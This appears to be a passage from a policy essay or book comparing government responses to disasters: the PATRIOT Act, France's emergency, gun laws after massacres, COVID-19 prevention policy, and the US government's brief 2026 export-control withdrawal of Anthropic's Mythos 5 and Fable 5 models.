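*Civil Liberties vs. Security* (Davis and Silver, 2004) found that people who felt more threatened supported civil liberties less, and that this effect depended on how much they trusted the government. The model in Davis's book *Negative Liberty* (Russell Sage Foundation) predicts that people who felt no threat and never trusted the federal government would choose civil liberties over security in 67 to 72% of cases, compared with 46 to 50% for people who felt very threatened and always trusted it.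 But the interaction between threat and trust is not statistically significant in the book's regression, so it is safer to say that each separately weakened support for civil liberties.

Davis and Silver interviewed some of the same people again in 2003 and 2004. Support for civil liberties had risen, but not by much. The share who opposed indefinite detention of foreign suspects rose from 51% to 61%, and the share who defended teachers' right to criticise rose from 38% to 53%, while opinion on wiretapping and searches hardly moved. Between the second and third interviews, people who lost trust in the government moved towards civil liberties, while changes in how threatened people felt made no significant difference. This last analysis covered 275 people, because most of the original sample had dropped out.

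In March 2001, 30% of Americans trusted the government most or all of the time. Soon after the September 11 attacks 65% did, but by December the figure had fallen to 49%. An administration that wants new powers after such an attack therefore has a few months when public trust is unusually high, and the PATRIOT Act passed during those months.

People also viewed the Act as a whole more favorably than its parts. In 2003, 62% thought it would make them safer, although 40% thought it would reduce their civil liberties. Twenty years after the attacks, AP-NORC's *Civil liberties and security* (2021) found that 54% of Americans still thought it was sometimes necessary to give up rights to fight terrorism. Among Republicans, the share fell from 69% in 2011 to 46% in 2021. A Democrat was president in both years, so a change in the president's party cannot explain the fall.

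### The extra deaths on the roads

Fear also changed how people travelled. Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, suspected that many Americans who avoided flying after the attacks had driven instead, which is far more dangerous per mile. His paper *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* compared road deaths in the last three months of 2001 with earlier years. Science News' *9/11's Fatal Road Toll* reports 353 more deaths than the average for the same months of 1996 to 2000, which exceeds the roughly 250 passengers and crew who died on the four hijacked planes. Gigerenzer later estimated about 1,500 extra deaths over a full year.

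The estimate depends on the baseline. Other researchers projected the trend from early 2001 and got 1,018 extra deaths for the same three months. A reply to *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* raised the problem of the ecological fallacy, which is drawing conclusions about individuals from totals. National figures cannot show that the people who died on the roads would otherwise have flown. Still, air travel fell in the same months that driving on rural interstate highways and road deaths rose. Several hundred extra deaths is a reasonable guess, and 1,500 is possible.

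No law caused these deaths, so they are not among the harms of the PATRIOT Act. They resemble the deaths from coal smoke after Germany closed its reactors, because in both cases people avoided a vivid danger by accepting a larger, more familiar one.

### France's state of emergency and Norway's restraint

After gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris on the night of 13 November 2015, President François Hollande used an existing power, declaring a state of emergency under a 1955 law written for the war in Algeria. Officials could search homes and confine people to their towns without a judge's prior approval, ban demonstrations and close places of worship. A week later the National Assembly voted 551 to 6 to extend the emergency.

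Police used the powers to carry out more than 4,000 searches, most in the first few months, and very few led to terrorism charges. Officials also used the powers against people who had nothing to do with terrorism, confining environmental activists to their homes during the Paris climate conference. Amnesty International later counted 639 orders barring specific people from protests, 574 of them related to protests against a labour law reform.

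On 14 July 2016 Hollande announced that the state of emergency would end later that month. That evening a man drove a lorry through a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, and parliament extended the emergency again. It ended on 1 November 2017, after almost two years, because parliament had passed an ordinary law that kept milder versions of the main powers. Officials could still confine suspects to an area and close places of worship, though they now needed a judge's permission to search a home. These measures were due to expire at the end of 2020, but parliament extended them by seven months and then made them permanent in July 2021.

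On 22 July 2011, Anders Behring Breivik killed eight people with a bomb in Oslo, Norway, and then killed 69 more, most of them teenagers, on the island of Utøya. Prime Minister Jens Stoltenberg promised "more democracy, more openness". The government declared no emergency, and an ordinary court tried Breivik in public. A year later, an independent commission reported that police could have reached the island sooner, and that officials had decided years before the attack to close the street where the bomb went off but had never done so.

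Norway did change some laws, but slowly. In 2013 parliament made it a crime for a person acting alone to prepare a terrorist attack. The commission had also recommended banning semi-automatic rifles like the one Breivik used, and a ban took effect in 2021.

Davis's findings suggest that Norwegians, who trust their government more than most people do, would have accepted tougher measures if Stoltenberg had asked for them. The restraint therefore probably owed a lot to the leadership. But the two countries faced different dangers. Police arrested Breivik on the day of his attacks and he had no accomplices, while the Paris attackers belonged to a network whose other members bombed Brussels four months later.

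Legislatures can also refuse powers that governments request after an attack. After the London bombings of July 2005, Tony Blair asked Parliament to let police hold terrorist suspects for 90 days without charge. The House of Commons rejected 90 days and allowed 28. The 28-day limit needed renewing every year, and in January 2011 a new government let it fall back to 14.

Bjørnskov and Voigt (2020), in *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?*, studied 79 countries with Western-style constitutions. Governments were more likely to declare a state of emergency the more terrorist incidents their countries had suffered. They were less likely to do so in election years, presumably because they expected voters to dislike it. Repression generally increased substantially after a declaration. Countries already under a state of emergency were more likely to suffer further attacks.

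The result about further attacks shows only that emergencies do not reliably stop terrorism, since governments declare them when they expect more violence and are sometimes right. The finding on repression is stronger because it matches what happened in France. In a later paper, *Much Ado about Nothing?* (2025), Bjørnskov and Voigt conclude that the attacks themselves, rather than counterterrorism laws or constitutional limits, drive how governments respond. If so, the text of a statute matters less than civil libertarians and security officials suppose, and the decision to declare an emergency matters more. A Utrecht University team that studied the Netherlands' neighbours was similarly cautious in *Emergency measures not always the best response to terrorist threats*, finding that the authorities had little control over the measures' side effects.

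### Gun laws in Australia and New Zealand

On 28 April 1996 a man with semi-automatic rifles killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Twelve days later the federal, state and territory governments agreed to ban most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns, to register every gun, and to license only people with a genuine reason to own one. The federal government bought back about 650,000 guns and paid for them with a temporary income tax levy.

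Officials had already been discussing national gun laws since two massacres in Melbourne in 1987. At a meeting that year, the premier of New South Wales predicted that nothing would happen until there was a massacre in Tasmania, one of the states that resisted. John Howard, the prime minister in 1996, was a conservative with a large new majority, and many of the angriest gun owners were his voters.

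Australia had 13 shootings with at least five dead in the 18 years up to 1996, and none in the following 22. Gun deaths also fell, but they had already been falling, and researchers still argue about how much of the decline the 1996 gun law caused. In December 2025 two gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah event on Bondi Beach in Sydney. Within two weeks, New South Wales limited how many guns one person may own. The same bill let police restrict protests for up to three months after a terrorist attack.

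The New Zealand law followed the murder of 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch on 15 March 2019. The gunman held an ordinary licence, which allowed him to buy semi-automatic rifles that came with small magazines. He then fitted large magazines, which turned the rifles into weapons that should have required a special permit. A 1997 government review had recommended banning military-style semi-automatics, and in 2017 ministers had rejected most of a parliamentary committee's proposals for tighter gun laws.

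Within a day, Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern promised new laws, and within a week she restricted sales. Parliament introduced the bill on 1 April, gave the public about two days to comment, and passed it on 10 April by 119 votes to 1. It banned most semi-automatic guns, large magazines, and parts for assembling banned weapons. A buyback collected more than 56,000 guns for about NZ$100 million. Nobody knows what share of the banned weapons that was, because New Zealand had no gun register.

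The ban closed one gap that the gunman had used, but licensing was another. A royal commission found in 2020 that police had handled his licence application badly, accepting as a referee a man who knew him mainly through online gaming. After a much longer argument, Parliament passed a second law in 2020, by 63 votes to 57, that dealt with licensing and set up a gun register. In 2025 a more conservative government drafted a replacement for the country's main gun law. The draft kept both the ban and the register, over the objections of ACT, the coalition party that had cast the only vote against the ban in 2019.

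### Gun laws in the American states

The United States has had far more mass shootings than either country, and each side of its gun debate has proposals ready. *The impact of mass shootings on gun policy* (2020), by Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin, measures how shootings affect legislation in the fifty states, using more than 20,000 gun bills and about 3,200 gun laws from 1989 to 2014. It compares the number of bills in a state in the year after a mass shooting with the number in that state's other years and in states that had no shooting. Because nobody can predict where the next mass shooting will happen, the comparison is fairly close to an experiment.

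A mass shooting raised the number of gun bills in the state where it happened by about 15% in the following year. That is two or three more bills in an average state, which had about 16 a year. Shootings with more news coverage had larger effects. Mass shootings caused only about 0.13% of American gun deaths in the period studied, but each of those deaths produced about 80 times as many bills as an ordinary gun homicide.

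In states with Republican-controlled legislatures, the number of enacted laws loosening gun controls doubled in the year after a mass shooting. In states with Democratic legislatures, shootings had no significant effect on the laws that passed. Overall, the economists found no significant rise in laws tightening gun controls.

Shootings may still sometimes lead to stricter laws. States pass only two or three gun laws a year on average, which makes modest effects hard to detect. The method also compares states with one another, so it misses the effect of any shooting that influences the whole country at once, as the murder of 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook school in Connecticut did in 2012. But the result on looser laws shows that a disaster does not push every legislature in the same direction. Gun-rights groups believe that armed citizens stop killers, so they see a massacre as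 a reason to let more people carry guns.

Public opinion splits in a similar way. Frey and Kirk, in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Attitudes toward Gun Restrictions*, used a national survey that happened to be under way during several mass shootings between 1987 and 2018. Support for stricter gun permits rose only among Democrats, except after school shootings, when it rose among Republicans too. Florida's response to a school shooting fits this exception. Three weeks after a former student killed 17 people at a school in Parkland in February 2018, the state's Republican legislature raised the minimum age for buying a rifle to 21 and let judges take guns from people who posed a danger. The same law also paid to train and arm some school staff, so it included proposals from both sides.

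Poliquin told UCLA Anderson Review that gun control advocates were now better organised and would be ready to promote specific policies whenever the subject made the news. The same article reports that more than 400 cities and towns in 20 states had passed resolutions against enforcing new gun laws.

### The five questions

| Question | USA PATRIOT Act, 2001 | New Zealand's gun law, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
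| Was there a ready proposal? | Yes, largely powers that Congress had refused in 1996 | Yes in outline, from the review of 1997 |
| How fast was the response, and who wrote it? | 45 days; the Justice Department, then leaders of Congress in private | 26 days; the government and its officials, with about two days for public comment |
| Did it address the cause? | Partly, by letting agencies share information; many of the other powers had little to do with the attacks | Yes for the weapons; the faults in licensing had to wait for a second law |
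| What did it cost? | The privacy of almost everyone who used a phone, for little measurable security | About NZ$100 million, and the loss of guns that many owners had used lawfully |
| What was left ten years later? | Nearly everything; bulk collection ended after 14 years, and three powers lapsed after 18 | Too early to say; the ban and the register were still in place after six |

The PATRIOT Act's surveillance powers were illiberal, but its rules on sharing information were sensible. The New Zealand law was sensible, although Parliament rushed it at least as much as Congress rushed the PATRIOT Act. It dealt with one weapon and one loophole, and anyone could read the text and see whom it affected. Section 215 of the PATRIOT Act was a short passage in a very long law, and its most important use stayed secret for years.

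## The COVID-19 pandemic and the prevention of the next one

COVID-19 killed far more people than all the disasters described so far combined. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that it caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone. Doubters cite it more than any other case because governments have done little since then to prevent another pandemic, though they have done more than the doubters usually admit. They amended the international rules on outbreaks and adopted a treaty, which no country can sign yet. The United States banned federal funding for research that makes viruses more dangerous, but about half of the American states took powers away from their health officials.

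Stay-at-home orders covered about 3.9 billion people by April 2020, according to *Political Beliefs and Legitimacy of Government Restrictions During the COVID-19 Pandemic*. These and other emergency measures responded to COVID-19 but did nothing to prevent the next pandemic.

### What reformers wanted and what they got

Reformers wanted safer laboratories, earlier detection of outbreaks, cleaner indoor air, larger stockpiles and limits on research that makes viruses more dangerous. Experts had recommended most of this before 2020. In September 2021 the Biden administration proposed spending $65 billion on pandemic preparedness over seven to ten years, but Congress never funded most of it.

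Congress did pass a smaller law in December 2022. It created a permanent pandemic office in the White House and barred federal money for research in countries such as China on the most dangerous pathogens. President Trump left the office almost empty in 2025. In September 2026, the Atlantic Council think tank's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* urged him to rebuild that capacity. His administration had by then begun to revive some of the biosecurity work it had cut, but The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* attributes this to fear of AI-assisted biological attacks.

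Early detection made the most progress. In September 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) started a national programme to test sewage for the coronavirus. It grew to more than a thousand sites and added other diseases, though in 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting most of its budget. The programme mostly tests for known viruses. Projects that read all the genetic material in a sample, and so might detect a new virus, are much smaller. Abroad, a World Bank fund that helps poorer countries detect outbreaks had awarded about $885 million by the end of 2024. The WHO and the World Bank had estimated the funding shortfall at about $10 billion a year.

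In the US, the pandemic led to recommendations for cleaner indoor air but no national requirement. In 2023 the CDC recommended replacing or filtering the air in a room at least five times an hour, and the American society of ventilation engineers published a standard for the air in buildings during outbreaks. Building owners don't have to follow either one unless a state or city writes it into its building code.

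The American stockpile held about 12 million N95 masks when the pandemic began and more than 750 million in early 2022, when the government gave 400 million away. Masks expire, so the stockpile lasts only as long as Congress keeps paying to replace them. In August 2025 the health department cancelled 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, to develop vaccines with the mRNA technology used in the fastest-developed COVID-19 vaccines.

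In October 2020, China passed a biosecurity law that covers laboratory safety. The proposal predated the outbreak, as the legislature had received a first draft a year earlier. In 2024, WHO members adopted a nonbinding resolution on laboratory safety. WHO teams inspect the two laboratories that hold the world's remaining smallpox virus, but no international body inspects the other laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens.

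### The amended health regulations and the Pandemic Agreement

The International Health Regulations are binding rules on how countries report and respond to outbreaks, and nearly every country has accepted them. In January 2022 the United States proposed amendments to make countries share information faster, and other governments added hundreds of their own. WHO members adopted a compromise on 1 June 2024, which came into force on 19 September 2025. WHO's director-general can now declare a "pandemic emergency", a new, higher level of alert. Each country must name an authority to carry out the rules, which a new committee oversees, but there are no penalties for breaking them.

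The United States rejected the amendments two months before they came into force. The Trump administration called them a threat to American sovereignty, although WHO still cannot order any country to impose a lockdown or require a vaccine. The United States left WHO in January 2026.

Governments agreed at the end of 2021 to negotiate a separate treaty, missed their first deadline in 2024, and adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. The agreement does not bind anyone yet, although WHO describes it as legally binding. WHO (2026) said in a statement on 1 May that countries cannot sign or ratify it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits of studying them. Sixty countries must then ratify it for it to take effect.

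Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would set aside 20% of the vaccines, tests and treatments they made during a pandemic for WHO to distribute, at least half of that free. Poorer countries want firm guarantees because many of them waited months for vaccines in 2021. Richer countries with large drug companies worry that strict terms would discourage research.

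Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline and gave themselves another year. In September they were still discussing which pathogens count as having pandemic potential, which laboratories and databases would take part, and whom the advisory group would report to (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). That month one of the Agreement's original negotiators warned against further delay (Health Policy Watch, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, 2026). In November governments again promised to finish by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

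If they succeed, the agreement will open for signature more than five years after negotiations began. Governments agreed on the conventions that followed Chernobyl in five months, but those conventions called for little more than sharing information. The Pandemic Agreement calls for vaccines and money, but it still deals mainly with the response to a pandemic. On prevention, it calls for countries to make plans, including plans for laboratory safety and for diseases that spread from animals.

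### American policy on risky virus research

Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new abilities, often so that scientists can learn which natural changes would be dangerous. In 2011 two teams altered H5N1 bird flu until it spread through the air between ferrets. The US government stopped funding such work on influenza and two kinds of coronavirus in 2014, then resumed it in 2017 with an extra review. The Biden administration wrote a stricter review policy in 2024. On 5 May 2025, the day before that policy was due to take effect, Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and to write a new policy.

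They issued it on 20 July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for work that could seriously harm society and that aims at, or runs a substantial risk of, any of seven outcomes:

- making a biological agent more harmful;
- weakening immunity or a vaccine against it;
- making it resist treatment or escape detection;
- making it more stable or easier to spread;
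- changing which species or tissues it infects;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- recreating an extinct agent, such as the influenza virus of 1918.

The ban also covers mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of the molecules of life.

Researchers must send borderline projects to a single independent board, which should make a recommendation within 90 days. A researcher or university that fails to report banned work can lose current funding and up to five years of future funding. Universities that take federal money must also report privately funded work of this kind every year, but they may continue it. The drafters acknowledge that stopping such work nationwide would require a new law. Agencies had until mid-November 2026 to send universities detailed instructions.

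Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist, has long argued for tighter control. But he thinks the policy is so uncertain in practice that it could turn out too loose or too strict, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the controversy. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thinks the policy is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. About half of the 40 projects that the government suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

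The wording of the federal ban on "dangerous" gain-of-function research leaves its scope unclear. Adapting a virus to infect mice is a routine step in testing treatments, but it changes which species the virus infects, so whether the ban applies depends on how officials judge the possible harm to society. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology objected that the ban would weaken the response to future outbreaks. One of the society's officers wanted the government to spend money on safer facilities and training instead.

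### State laws against health officials' powers

States hold most public health powers in the United States, and the pandemic made prevention harder at the state level. From January 2021 to May 2022, state legislators introduced 1,531 bills on emergency health powers, according to the Center for Public Health Law Research (2023) at Temple University. Legislators in 43 states and Washington, DC, passed 191 of them. Of these laws, 65 in 25 states limited emergency authority, and 17 in 12 states strengthened public health.

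Other counts differ because they include different restrictions. KFF Health News' *Over Half of States Have Rolled Back Public Health Powers in Pandemic*, which included bans on mask and vaccine requirements, found rollbacks in at least 26 states by September 2021. Moran-McCabe and Baumle's (2022) *Sentinel Surveillance of Emerging Laws Limiting Public Health Emergency Orders* counted only limits on governors and state health officials, and found them in 21.

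Some laws put a time limit on emergency orders or let the legislature end them. Others gave the final decision to local politicians. In Indiana, for example, county commissioners could overturn a health officer's order. Tennessee stopped its governor and health officials from requiring COVID-19 vaccination. Montana went further, sharply limiting quarantine and barring employers, including hospitals, from requiring any vaccine.

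Supporters called these laws a check on the executive. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group with corporate backers, had circulated a model bill, and KFF Health News thinks it inspired dozens of state bills. A spokesman for the group argued that governors had handed too much authority to unelected health officials.

That is a reasonable argument for time limits and legislative votes. Moran-McCabe and Baumle, who oppose most of these laws, also endorse time limits as long as officials can renew an order. But it is a poor argument for banning particular measures in advance, since the next disease may be more dangerous than COVID-19. Oregon made this mistake in 1989, during the AIDS crisis, when it barred employers from requiring health workers to take an HIV vaccine if one ever appeared. KFF Health News found that the same law was an obstacle to COVID-19 vaccine requirements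 32 years later.

Nobody has shown how many deaths the new limits have caused. In 2022, Moran-McCabe and Baumle found no study of the limits' effects, and they described research on the limits themselves as incomplete.

The backlash seemed to fade for a while. Huang Briggs, Platt and Zellers (2024), in *Recent State Legislative Attempts to Restructure Public Health Authority*, counted 42 more laws between May 2022 and October 2023. Laws limiting vaccine measures still outnumbered laws supporting them. But in the first months of 2023 most bills against school vaccination requirements failed, and eight states changed their laws to let more kinds of health workers give vaccines. Indiana's legislature, which had overridden the governor in 2021 to weaken health officers' powers, gave local health departments more money in 2023 on a state commission's recommendation. Huang Briggs and her colleagues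 concluded that the trend had reversed.

In 2025 Idaho passed a Medical Freedom Act, which stops governments, schools and businesses from requiring any "medical intervention" unless federal law requires it, according to Healthbeat's *Idaho’s Medical Freedom Act disarms public health* (2025). When measles reached two South Carolina schools that year, officials quarantined more than 150 unvaccinated children, five of whom developed symptoms at home. ProPublica reports that such a quarantine would now be illegal in Idaho. By 2026 campaigners were promoting similar laws in more than half a dozen other states, according to Pluribus News.

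### Why so little prevention followed

This is partly because nobody has settled where the virus came from. Some American intelligence agencies favour natural infection from animals. The FBI, the Energy Department and, since January 2025, the CIA favour a laboratory accident, though the Energy Department and the CIA do so with low confidence. A WHO advisory group concluded in June 2025 that the available evidence pointed towards animals, but that it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had withheld information it needed.

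Both animal markets and laboratories can start a pandemic, so both deserve better rules whichever one started COVID-19. China banned the eating of wild land animals in February 2020, while its officials denied that a laboratory was involved. But because the origin was disputed, limits on virus research came to look like an accusation against scientists, and many of the people best able to write good rules spent their time defending their field. After the Elixir poisonings, by contrast, a laboratory identified the solvent within days and nobody seriously disputed the finding.

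But the dispute cannot be the whole explanation. In a 2023 poll, about two-thirds of Americans thought the virus had probably come from a laboratory, but Congress still did not ban the research.

Party politics explains more. Republicans wanted limits on virus research and on health officials, while Democrats wanted money for vaccines, surveillance and the WHO. Each party treated the other's preventive measures as part of a quarrel over lockdowns and masks. In *Weakened public health powers raise outbreak risks* (Stein, 2026), Lawrence Gostin, a professor of public health law, said that government overreach had become part of the national lore. When Republicans took over the federal government in 2025, they restricted the research and cut the preparedness work. A country could sensibly restrict the research without cutting preparedness, but no large group of American politicians was asking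 for that.

Exhaustion also played a part. KFF Health News and the Associated Press counted at least 303 state and local health leaders who had left their posts by September 2021. When North Dakota's legislature considered its bills that year, the state had no health director to argue against them, because three had resigned in 2020. Those who stayed were busy with the largest vaccination campaign in American history.

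Voters also remember closed schools and lost wages, but they can't see the pandemics that prevention stopped. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded presidents for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness. They estimated that each dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage. Voters undervalue prevention for every kind of disaster, so this cannot explain why drug safety did better than pandemic prevention. One difference is that the drug laws put most of the cost on companies, while pandemic prevention needs public money every year.

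### Yudkowsky and Soares on COVID-19

In August 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares used the pandemic in If Anyone Builds It to argue that people respond badly to shocks. They wrote that few scientists do gain-of-function research and that it has brought few benefits, so banning it would do little harm. They thought even a small chance that it had killed millions should have been enough to justify a ban, yet it continued "largely unfettered" around the world.

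The United States, which spends more public money on biomedical research than any other country, has since adopted much of what they said the pandemic had failed to bring about. Trump had already suspended federal funding when they wrote, as they mentioned in a note, and the July 2026 policy made the ban explicit.

Their broader point still holds. The ban came more than six years after the outbreak, and a slow response would do little against a fast-growing danger. The ban doesn't cover privately funded research in the United States, or research in other countries unless it has American funding. It rests on an executive order, which the next president can revoke. The pandemic also left the issue more partisan than before, as they suspected.

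They were wrong to call the ban easy, though. American officials have had to decide which experiments it covers, and the suspended tuberculosis projects suggest that they chose badly at first. Soares's older claim that the research has few defenders also looks weaker now that the main society of microbiologists has objected.

How the ban came about fits another part of their argument better. Officials who already believed in a laboratory leak won an election and acted on that belief, much as officials who already wanted to invade Iraq did so after the 2001 attacks.

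### The five questions

| Question | US limits on virus research | International rules | State laws curbing health officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a ready proposal? | Yes: the funding pause of 2014 and the review policy of 2024 | Partly: the existing regulations, but no treaty text | Yes, including a conservative group's model bill |
| How fast was the response, and who wrote it? | Five years to the suspension and six to the policy; the White House and federal agencies | Four years for the amendments and five for the Agreement; national diplomats | About a year; state legislators, mostly Republicans |
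| Did it address the cause? | Only if the virus came from a laboratory, though the risk is real either way | Partly, through faster alerts and sharing | No; they addressed the restrictions |
| What did it cost? | 40 suspended projects and some useful research that nobody will start | Little so far | Weaker responses to outbreaks, with no reliable total |
| What was left in December 2026? | The policy, which a later president can revoke | The amendments, without the United States; an Agreement that nobody can sign | Most of the limits, and a stricter law in Idaho |

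The pandemic brought no lasting change on indoor air or on most of the funding that reformers wanted. The amended regulations are a modest example of sensible regulation. The American research ban probably has a sensible aim, but its details may prove an overreaction. The state laws are harder to classify, because legislators were reacting against the government's response to the disaster rather than to the disaster itself. Time limits on emergency orders strengthen legislatures, which is the opposite of an illiberal response, but a ban on quarantine leaves officials without a tool they will probably need again.

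## The forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026

In June 2026 the United States government acted quickly against an AI danger although nobody had reported any harm. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Both were available again 18 days later. By then officials had also persuaded OpenAI to limit the first release of its next model, and critics on the left and right were saying that the government had begun licensing AI models without a law authorizing it.

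### From a voluntary order to a forced withdrawal

The episode started with Anthropic's warning about its own Mythos model. In April Anthropic gave the model to a limited group of companies and institutions. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic thought it was too good at finding security flaws in software to distribute more widely. The warning led to an executive order without any disaster, much as David Krueger would expect.

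President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May. The order tells the National Security Agency to use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Developers and officials could choose those partners together. The order also states that nothing in the section on these measures authorises mandatory licensing.

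Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in early June, with safeguards limiting what it would do in cybersecurity. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, the company received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. From then on it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

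Anthropic's staff then met officials almost every day. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved partners use Mythos 5 again. He wrote that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

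Also on 26 June, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6, but only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said officials had requested this. Chief executive Sam Altman called the limit "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

### The official reason and the unofficial ones

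The only official reason is in a letter from Lutnick, which Reuters saw. He cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, Karen Freifeld of Reuters reported. Anthropic said the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had offered evidence only verbally.

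The rest came from unnamed officials. In *Scoop: Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (Axios, 2026), an administration official said that another company had claimed to have found a way around the models' safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused a request to pause the release. The official also said that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems, perhaps within weeks. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official who blamed the way Anthropic had responded to the concerns.

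Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who had raised concerns that week, a source told Reuters (*Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown*, The Straits Times, 2026). Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026) traces the episode to a phone call from Jassy. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and also sells its own AI models.

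The unnamed official's account fits the dates, but nobody has confirmed a connection. The June order gave federal agencies until 2 July to start improving their cyber defences, and the controls ended two days before that deadline. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* says Anthropic had added safeguards, while Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* could not establish what had changed officials' minds.

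### A tool made for chips and Chinese buyers

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main American law on exports with both civilian and military uses. Under it, the Commerce Department can privately notify a company, through an "is informed" letter, that a particular export now needs a licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. It does not publish them, and they often come before a broader public rule.

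The letter to Anthropic cited the department's power to put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and its power to require a licence where a product might reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, explains why this use of these powers was new.

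Commerce had never before treated a model itself, rather than its source code or its weights (the numbers that training produces), as controlled technology. Anthropic's customers never receive the model; they send it requests over the internet. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had told companies that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests it did not already have that power. The rule on military intelligence is tied to particular countries, but the letter covered every foreigner, including citizens of close allies.

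Mayer Brown thought the models' reported abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. The department's concern was therefore easier to justify than the scope of its order.

On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence he had, what would persuade him to lift the controls, and whether he had followed the Act's rules on consulting other agencies and notifying the public. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one.

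An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. A Just Security article published shortly before the withdrawal had predicted that courts would immediately stop any permit system without plausible support in a statute. But Lutnick cited a statute and lifted the controls in less than three weeks, so a court had little left to stop.

### The criticisms and the defence

Critics object first that nobody outside the government knew the standard. The House members asked whether other models had the same abilities and whether officials had tested them. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed exposed only minor, known software flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. The company had an interest in saying so, but officials left those models on the market and published no evidence against the claim.

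But a weak demonstration does not prove that the danger was small. A skilled attacker might have got more from the same method, and Fable was a restricted version of a model that Anthropic had thought too risky for wide release. Anthropic concedes that no developer can currently make safeguards perfect, and argues that nearly all new releases would have to stop if a narrow gap were enough to recall a model. That is a good argument against making the June decision a general rule, but a weaker one against a short pause while officials investigated.

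The other serious worry is favouritism. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on military uses of its models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says it was therefore hard to tell whether officials feared the model or wanted to hurt a company they disliked. OpenAI was on better terms with the administration and still had to delay GPT-5.6, which is evidence against the second explanation. But OpenAI negotiated the limit before launch, whereas Anthropic had to withdraw a model that people were already using.

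Supporters of the decision can point out that officials acted within days of the warning, though Congress had given them no law for this purpose. Just Security's lawyers thought that one-off private letters might be the department's only option unless the government accepted broader safety rules. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that strongly criticises the new system, concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

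The best argument in the order's defence is that its controls lasted only 18 days, whereas France kept its 2015 state of emergency for almost two years and Congress kept most of the PATRIOT Act. But the order applied "until further notice", according to a Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), so the controls ended only because Lutnick chose to lift them.

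### Whether the government now licenses models

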